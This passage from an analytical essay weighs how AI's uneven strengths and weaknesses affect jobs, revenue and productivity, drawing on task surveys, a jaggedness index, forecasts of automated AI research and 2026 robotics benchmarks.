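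A larger effect could come from jobs that firms never fill. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than there would be if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs and names AI as a possible cause.

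AI is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because in April 2023 GPT-4 was one month old and few firms could have automated much with it. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology could have started the decline, with AI adding to it later. It would help to know whether hiring fell most for the tasks that AI learned to do, and only after it learned them.

### Fast revenue growth in a large economy

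The AI companies' own sales look much stronger. Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts found that superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that AI's progress is visible only on benchmarks, since customers are paying to use AI. It fits the argument that a few strong capabilities can be very valuable even if AI does most other work badly. Kan and colleagues expect the most expensive models to be worth their price in only some fields, but a company can earn a great deal from those fields alone.

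But total revenue can't show whether a few customers are paying large sums for coding and research or millions of people are paying a little for everyday help. It also can't show that buyers are getting their money's worth, because some firms may still be experimenting. Sales broken down by type of use, with the share of customers who renew, would be better evidence about AI's strengths than the total.

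AI revenue can also grow fast while productivity grows at an ordinary rate, because the economy is so large. A hundred billion dollars of revenue is about a third of 1% of US GDP, and some of the customers are abroad. Even if customers got three dollars of value for each dollar they paid, the total benefit would be about 1% of GDP. Spread over a few years, that would be hard to see in productivity figures that vary by as much from year to year.

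### Three explanations for modest effects

Weak links could hold back output even where people use AI heavily. Adoption could be too slow for AI's strengths to matter much. Or AI could already be doing more good than the statistics record. All three explanations are consistent with productivity growth of 2.1%, but they imply different things about the firms that use AI most.

| Explanation | Firms that use AI heavily | What would raise measured growth |
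|---|---|---|
| Weak links | Gain little overall, because other tasks hold them back | AI that does the remaining tasks, or work that no longer needs them |
| Slow adoption | Gain a lot, but are still few | More firms using AI as these firms do |
| Mismeasurement | Gain a lot, partly in ways that statistics miss | Better statistics, or benefits that become easier to count |

Economic statistics may miss some of AI's benefits. A free answer to a medical question may be worth a lot to the person who gets it but add nothing to GDP. Firms also spend time learning to use AI and reorganizing their work. Statisticians count those hours as labor but don't fully count the resulting know-how as output, so measured productivity can look too low at first and too high later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Mismeasurement can't easily explain why most companies report no effect on their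 own profits, though lower prices and the cost of reorganizing might.

Comparing heavy and light users of AI could distinguish the effects of weak links from those of slow adoption, but only if the groups are otherwise similar. Firms that adopt AI early may have better managers, so they could have grown faster anyway. Comparisons across industries have a similar problem, since computing firms use AI more than others but also had unusually fast productivity growth long before generative AI. A more convincing study would introduce the same system in similar offices at different times, then track both their output and the time people spend checking the AI's work.

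The tests of whole jobs partly support the weak-link explanation, since Epoch's staff already know how to use the best models and still have to fix the models' work. But results from the Remote Labor Index suggest that slow adoption has become more important. A client who refused to use an AI agent for a freelance project in October 2025 lost almost nothing, but refusing an agent that succeeds 41% of the time can waste many hours.

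### Narayanan's argument that AI will spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to lag well behind its capabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says its transformative effects will unfold "over decades." He still expects AI to be important eventually, comparing it with the industrial revolution and predicting that future jobs will be radically different.

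According to this argument, technological change happens in stages. With electricity, scientists first worked out the principles, then companies turned them into useful products and customers learned what to do with them. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained fairly little. The large gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. By this account, an office that gives everyone a chatbot without reorganizing its work would also gain fairly little.

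If the main bottlenecks come after an AI acquires a capability, a benchmark can't show how soon that capability will matter. A talk on this view, listed in May (SUpost, 2026), proposed measuring how reliable AI is and how well it handles messy real tasks. The Remote Labor Index and Epoch's tests partly do this, but neither measures how long a firm takes to change its procedures.

The low rate of daily use fits Narayanan's account well. Rapid first adoption fits it less well, although trying a tool is much easier than reorganizing a company around it. Narayanan argues that workers should build skills that complement AI, because those who assume it will replace them could miss the best time to learn. That advice makes sense if Narayanan is right that the transition will take decades.

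Mazeika and colleagues give a reason to doubt that history is a good guide. The calculator replaced human calculators but couldn't do the jobs they moved to next, while an AI with general skills might learn those jobs too. Adopting AI may also take less reorganization than adopting electricity did. A client who hires a freelancer already sends a brief and receives a finished file, and could do the same with an AI. If an automation rate of 41% has no visible effect on freelance hiring in the next few years, that will be strong evidence for slow diffusion, because few markets are easier for AI to enter.

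Optimists can also reply that the economic data describe older AI. The productivity figures end in September, and Fable 5.2 came out in November. Most of the work in those figures was done without AI or with models weaker than the best available. Hong and colleagues expect much larger effects as AI reaches an acceptable standard on more tasks, because a person can then hand over a task instead of repairing each result. Mollick also assumes that firms will take time to catch up when he claims that the September models were already enough to transform large parts of the economy.

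That reply is reasonable for models released this autumn but weaker for older ones. Coding assistants have been useful to programmers for several years, so firms that write a lot of software should be among the first to show an effect. If the delay is about two years, firms that reorganized around the models of late 2025 should be pulling ahead of similar firms by late 2027. If they aren't, it will be hard to tell whether the delay is longer or whether there is a weak link that better models haven't removed.

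## Whether the weak spots are closing

How much a weak link matters depends on how long it lasts. If AI's weaknesses usually disappear within a year or two of its strengths appearing, the two sides disagree mainly about when AI will transform the economy. If some weaknesses last for decades, the two sides expect very different economies.

### Why some weaknesses may last

Moravec's paradox is one reason. Morris and colleagues summarize it as the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 finding that high-level reasoning takes little computation compared with low-level perception. Picking up a cup is easier than playing chess for people but harder for machines. The usual explanation is that evolution shaped human minds for skills such as seeing and grasping, so people don't notice how difficult they are.

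Coey doubts that this protects those skills from AI. Evolution also selected for recognizing faces, producing language and guessing what other people think, and AI has steadily caught up with people at all three. The paradox explains why AI learns some skills late, but it isn't a reason to think AI will never learn them.

Toner's reasons have more to do with how companies train and use AI. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This works very well for code and mathematics, where a computer can assign the score. It works badly for business strategy, because the results take years to appear, and for planning a child's summer from camps with different dates, reviews and friends attending. Planning the summer isn't intellectually demanding, but nobody has a good way to grade it.

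AI may also lack the information a job requires. A programmer can paste a whole program into a model, but one of Toner's colleagues manages research money through several awkward university websites. Some of the written guidance is out of date, and she has to know whom to ask for an exception. An AI that learned all this at Georgetown would have to start again at another university.

Memory makes this harder. In *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 post on One Useful Thing, Mollick names memory as a major source of jaggedness, because language models don't learn permanently from the tasks they do. An employee who hears in March that the finance office rejects scanned receipts still knows it in June, but a model needs a note about it every time. Such notes help, but somebody has to decide what to write down.

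Toner also distinguishes between friendly and hostile settings. People try to trick an AI that serves the public or an army, but not one that helps a chemist with research. Weaknesses that can be exploited this way could last longer than others, because attackers keep looking for new ones.

Toner's last category is physical work, which includes some work that looks purely mental. Her husband, a chemist, builds parts that don't quite work and then tinkers with them. An experienced colleague could advise him over video, which would usually be defined as a "cognitive task", but the advice would draw on 40 or 50 years of handling equipment.

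Some bottlenecks don't depend on what AI can do. Mollick points out that the FDA requires people to review drug applications, so a person would still have to review them even if a model could do it perfectly. A change in the rules could remove this bottleneck immediately, but better training can't.

### Reverse salients

Mollick expects AI's weaknesses to go away, and he bases his argument on an idea from Thomas Hughes, a historian who studied how electrical systems developed. Hughes noticed that progress often stalled on a single technical or social problem, which he called a reverse salient. Once engineers solved it, the whole system could move forward.

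Mollick's example is the slide deck. By late 2025, AI had for over a year been able to do the intellectually demanding work of reading a book, choosing the main points and deciding what each slide should contain. But Claude and ChatGPT had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were a little dull. Then Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator good enough to draw a complete slide with legible text. This one improvement made AI's earlier abilities useful, because Google's NotebookLM could now make each slide as a single picture, in any style the user wanted. The images still had flaws, and users couldn't edit them.

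If this pattern is common, AI's failure at a whole job is a poor guide to how far it is from doing that job. In a process that needs ten skills, an AI with nine may look almost as useless as an AI with two. Companies also have good reason to work on the missing skill. In an interview with the AI company Sana Labs, Mollick gave two earlier examples: counting the letters in "strawberry" and solving olympiad problems. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, closed both gaps within about a year. He added that the frontier usually expands without such leaps.

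Mollick doesn't expect every gap to close. He describes a study in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, which are detailed summaries of medical research, in two days. The researchers estimated that the same work would take humans about 12 work-years, and the AI was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email scientists to ask for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but an expert still had to handle them.

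Those two gaps look easy to close, since an AI agent can have an email account. The slide example is less reassuring than it first seems. When Fable 5.1 made its overcrowded graphic for Epoch, ten months after Mollick's post, it could draw well enough but was bad at choosing what to leave out, a weakness that mattered much less when AI couldn't draw a decent slide at all.

### Thousands of ordinary tasks

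Both sides can pick examples like these, so a broad survey is more useful. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI suddenly masters a few tasks at a time or improves at nearly all of them together. The March version covered more than 3,000 tasks, and the July revision covers 6,648.

The researchers started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to pick out the tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They collected up to two concrete examples of each task and gave every example to five models from a pool of 41. People with experience in the job then rated the answers from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see them. A 7 means the work is just good enough to use without edits, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better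 than an average worker's.

Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Longer tasks were only slightly harder. When a task took a person ten times as long, the success rate fell by about 7 percentage points.

METR's tests of software and research tasks had shown a much steeper drop. In the March version, Mertens and colleagues recalculated METR's slope and found it about three and a half times as steep as their own. With a steep slope, a slightly better model can go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length, which they call a crashing wave. With a flat slope, it gets somewhat better at everything, like a rising tide. They think the kind of task probably explains much of the difference in slope, since METR's tasks mostly have one right answer and office work often doesn't.

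AI is improving fairly fast. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that continues, AI will succeed at 88% to 97% of similar tasks by 2030, depending on their length, or 78% to 91% if the work has to be better than an average worker's.

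Mertens and colleagues call this an upper bound, because growth in computing power could slow. But the newest models they studied are more than a year old, and some evidence since then, such as the steep rise in Remote Labor Index scores, looks more like a wave. That rise may reflect how many skills a complete project needs at once.

Even a 2030 success rate at the top of the range would leave work for people. If a worker's week consists of ten such tasks and failures are independent, AI with a 97% success rate would complete all ten without needing edits in 74% of weeks. At an 88% success rate, it would do so in 28% of weeks.

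AI can also improve broadly without its weak areas catching up. In the survey, newer models' odds of success rose by about the same factor on short and long tasks. Suppose the same is true across kinds of work. Legal tasks had the lowest success rate, 49.8%, and the written parts of repair and maintenance jobs had the highest, 69.0%. If the odds rose by the same factor for both until legal work reached 88%, repair work would reach 94%. The gap would shrink from 19 points to 6, but legal tasks would fail about twice as often as repair tasks, up from 1.6 times as often today.

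The survey left out much of what AI does worst. It excluded purely physical tasks, and every prompt contained all the necessary information, so a model never had to search a file system or find the right person to ask. The survey is good evidence that AI is improving at nearly all kinds of written work once someone has supplied the context, but it can't show whether Toner's obstacles are shrinking.

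### Measuring the gap between best and worst

The jaggedness index from Morris and colleagues would measure unevenness directly. Its formula is

J = √[ ((z₁ − z̄)² + … + (z_N − z̄)²) / N ]

Here N is the number of tasks, each z is the model's distance from the human average on one task, and z̄ is the mean of these distances.

J was lower for Gemini 3 Pro than for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the underlying scores are more informative. On visual puzzles, the weaker task, Gemini went from 1.02 standard deviations below the human average to 0.47 above it, while its math score rose from 1.99 to 2.29. The most important change for automation is that the weaker score rose above the human average. J alone doesn't show this, because it would also fall if a model got worse at math.

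Morris and colleagues also cap each score, in the example at 3 standard deviations above or below the average, so that a few extreme results don't dominate. A model that went from 5 to 10 standard deviations above people at math would get a 3 both times. The index therefore can't measure the growth Coey means when he says the gap is widening because the best performance keeps rising. He could be right about the best performance even if fewer tasks remain below human level every year.

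The two-task example can't show whether the gap is shrinking, and Morris and colleagues leave measuring real models to later research. A convincing study would fix a long list of tasks in advance, including many that no computer can grade, and track the weakest tenth through several generations of models. If researchers instead kept replacing tasks that AI has mastered with ones it still fails, AI would look just as jagged even if the gap were shrinking.

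### From mathematics to everything else

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had improved at mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. About a month before his essay, a model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carried a million-dollar reward.

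In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. He expects AI to overcome these weaknesses through AI research, not because an AI that proves theorems must soon be good at everything else. He thinks AI will master that research as it mastered proofs, because both have results that are easy to check. Researchers can measure, for example, how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He thinks better learning methods will then improve AI at nearly everything.

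The comparison with mathematics is stronger than it may seem. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI companies need these abilities less than mathematicians do. A mathematician wants to understand why something is true, whereas a company can use any recipe that trains a better model. Trying thousands of well-defined ideas is therefore more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

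A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work, since an AI can raise a score without getting better at what the score should represent. Patel suggests measures that are hard to game, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. That is a sensible test of learning, but someone still has to check that progress on it carries over to ordinary jobs. The agents researchers have tested on open-ended AI research also did poorly without a ready-made score.

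History supports Patel's claim that better methods spread. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, began as a way to improve translation but also works for images. Developers first tested reasoning models on high school math and simple code, and the same methods now help in many fields.

He expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. But the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 left models extremely uneven, even as it made them better at basically everything. Another such jump might bring models above human level on most of their remaining weak tasks, or it might leave large gaps wherever scores and information are missing.

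Toner accepts that automated research may fix AI's remaining faults, but she would rather ask which abilities will arrive first and how many years apart. The disagreement depends on whether better methods will let AI learn a job as a new employee does, by watching, trying and asking questions for a few weeks. If so, the lack of context and automatic grading would matter much less. If AI still needs a score and a complete written brief, its skill at proofs will remain a poor guide to how well it handles a task like arranging summer camps.

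### Robots

Robotics is a good test of whether AI's old weaknesses can be overcome, because Moravec's paradox suggests that weakness at physical tasks should be among the last to go. According to 未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), OpenAI disbanded its robotics team five or six years ago and has now rebuilt a laboratory for humanoid robots.

The renewed interest came partly from GPT-6 Astra's unexpected skill at robotics. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that people tried the model on robots in September because it was good at 3D modeling. An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Its fifth attempt was very good.

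Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a more systematic test with a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. Each model practiced each task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

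The average hides very uneven results across tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Nearly every model failed at loading a dishwasher, and together they got five dishes into the rack in 90 episodes. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The pattern fits Moravec's paradox. These tasks were also only simulated, and a real kitchen has wet plates and breakable glasses.

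Tests on real robots show lower success rates but fast improvement. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports on 16 tasks that the robotics company XDOF gave to two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI had managed before, despite 143 earlier attempts at the T-shirt.

Google DeepMind took a different approach with Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model built specifically to control robots. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives the new model's results on some laboratory tasks that the earlier model did badly.

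| Task | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| XDOF's 16 tasks (GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.2 Astra) | 19.6% | 41.2% |
| Closing a toolbox lid (Gemini Robotics) | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug (Gemini Robotics) | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan (Gemini Robotics) | 0% | 52% |

The model's best-known result is a 96% success rate at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) explains that a humanoid robot moved metal brackets from bulk bins into containers in the order the production line needed. This was real factory work, but only one repetitive job. Google didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran.

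If the 96% refers to whole containers, a person has to correct one in 25. If it refers to single brackets and a container holds 20, only about 44% of containers will be entirely right (0.96²⁰). Neither the factory trial nor the simulation shows that a robot can do a range of physical jobs reliably.

#### General ability or special training

The robot results also help separate the two main reasons for expecting weaknesses to close. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that sells robot evaluations, compares 21 language models on robot and coding tests. Models that were better at coding were usually better with robots too (rank correlation 0.81). This makes sense because the models control robots by writing code, and it suggests that progress in a strong area can carry over to a weak one.

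The newest models' gains on robot tests don't match their gains in coding. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding score rose from the 79th to the 86th percentile, while the odds of outscoring a given rival on a robot test became about six times as high. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a larger coding gain over its sister model Gemini 4 Argon, from the 64th percentile to the 84th, but its odds on robot tests rose by only about 50%. Playground believes some companies have begun to train their models specifically for robots, though its data can't confirm this.

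If Playground is right, general progress made robotics promising enough for a company to work on, and that work then produced the sudden gains. This looks very much like the repair of a reverse salient. If so, a weakness nobody pays to fix could last much longer.

Robotics is still a weak spot. On one benchmark's hardest tasks, the best language model finishes one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground calculates that within a year the model would finish nine in ten at the pace of progress since September, or about a quarter of them at the pace of the past two years. The higher estimate extrapolates from only three months of progress.

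Progress with robots also doesn't necessarily mean that everything else will follow soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil expects AI to fold laundry with robots at roughly human speed by next year, but he expects full automation to take much longer.

### Why the last weakness gives a late signal

People who accept that the weak spots are closing may still want to wait until the last one has gone before they act. A hypothetical example illustrates Coey's objection to waiting. Suppose an AI's scores on five tasks are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, measured in standard deviations from the human average, and every score rises by 1 each year. Its average score today equals the human average. In two years, its worst score will reach the human average, but by then its average score will be 2, above about 98% of people, and its best will be 4.

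The more jagged the AI is, the later the signal comes. If the scores were −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, the lowest would take four years to reach human level, and by then the average would be 4 standard deviations above it. If a weakness is never fixed, perhaps because no company thinks it worthwhile, the signal never comes, however good the AI gets at everything else.

The share of tasks on which AI has reached a useful standard is an earlier sign of progress. Playground tracks a similar measure on five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and to 43% in the next three months. Checking only whether a robot could do the laundry would have shown no change over the same period.

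Waiting makes more sense for predicting growth in a strict weak-link process, because output depends on the worst task. But the other tasks keep improving, so the change could be abrupt once the last weakness is fixed. In the worked example on pay, a worker was most valuable shortly before the machine could do everything. A government that took the high pay as a sign that AI still needed people would have very little time to prepare.
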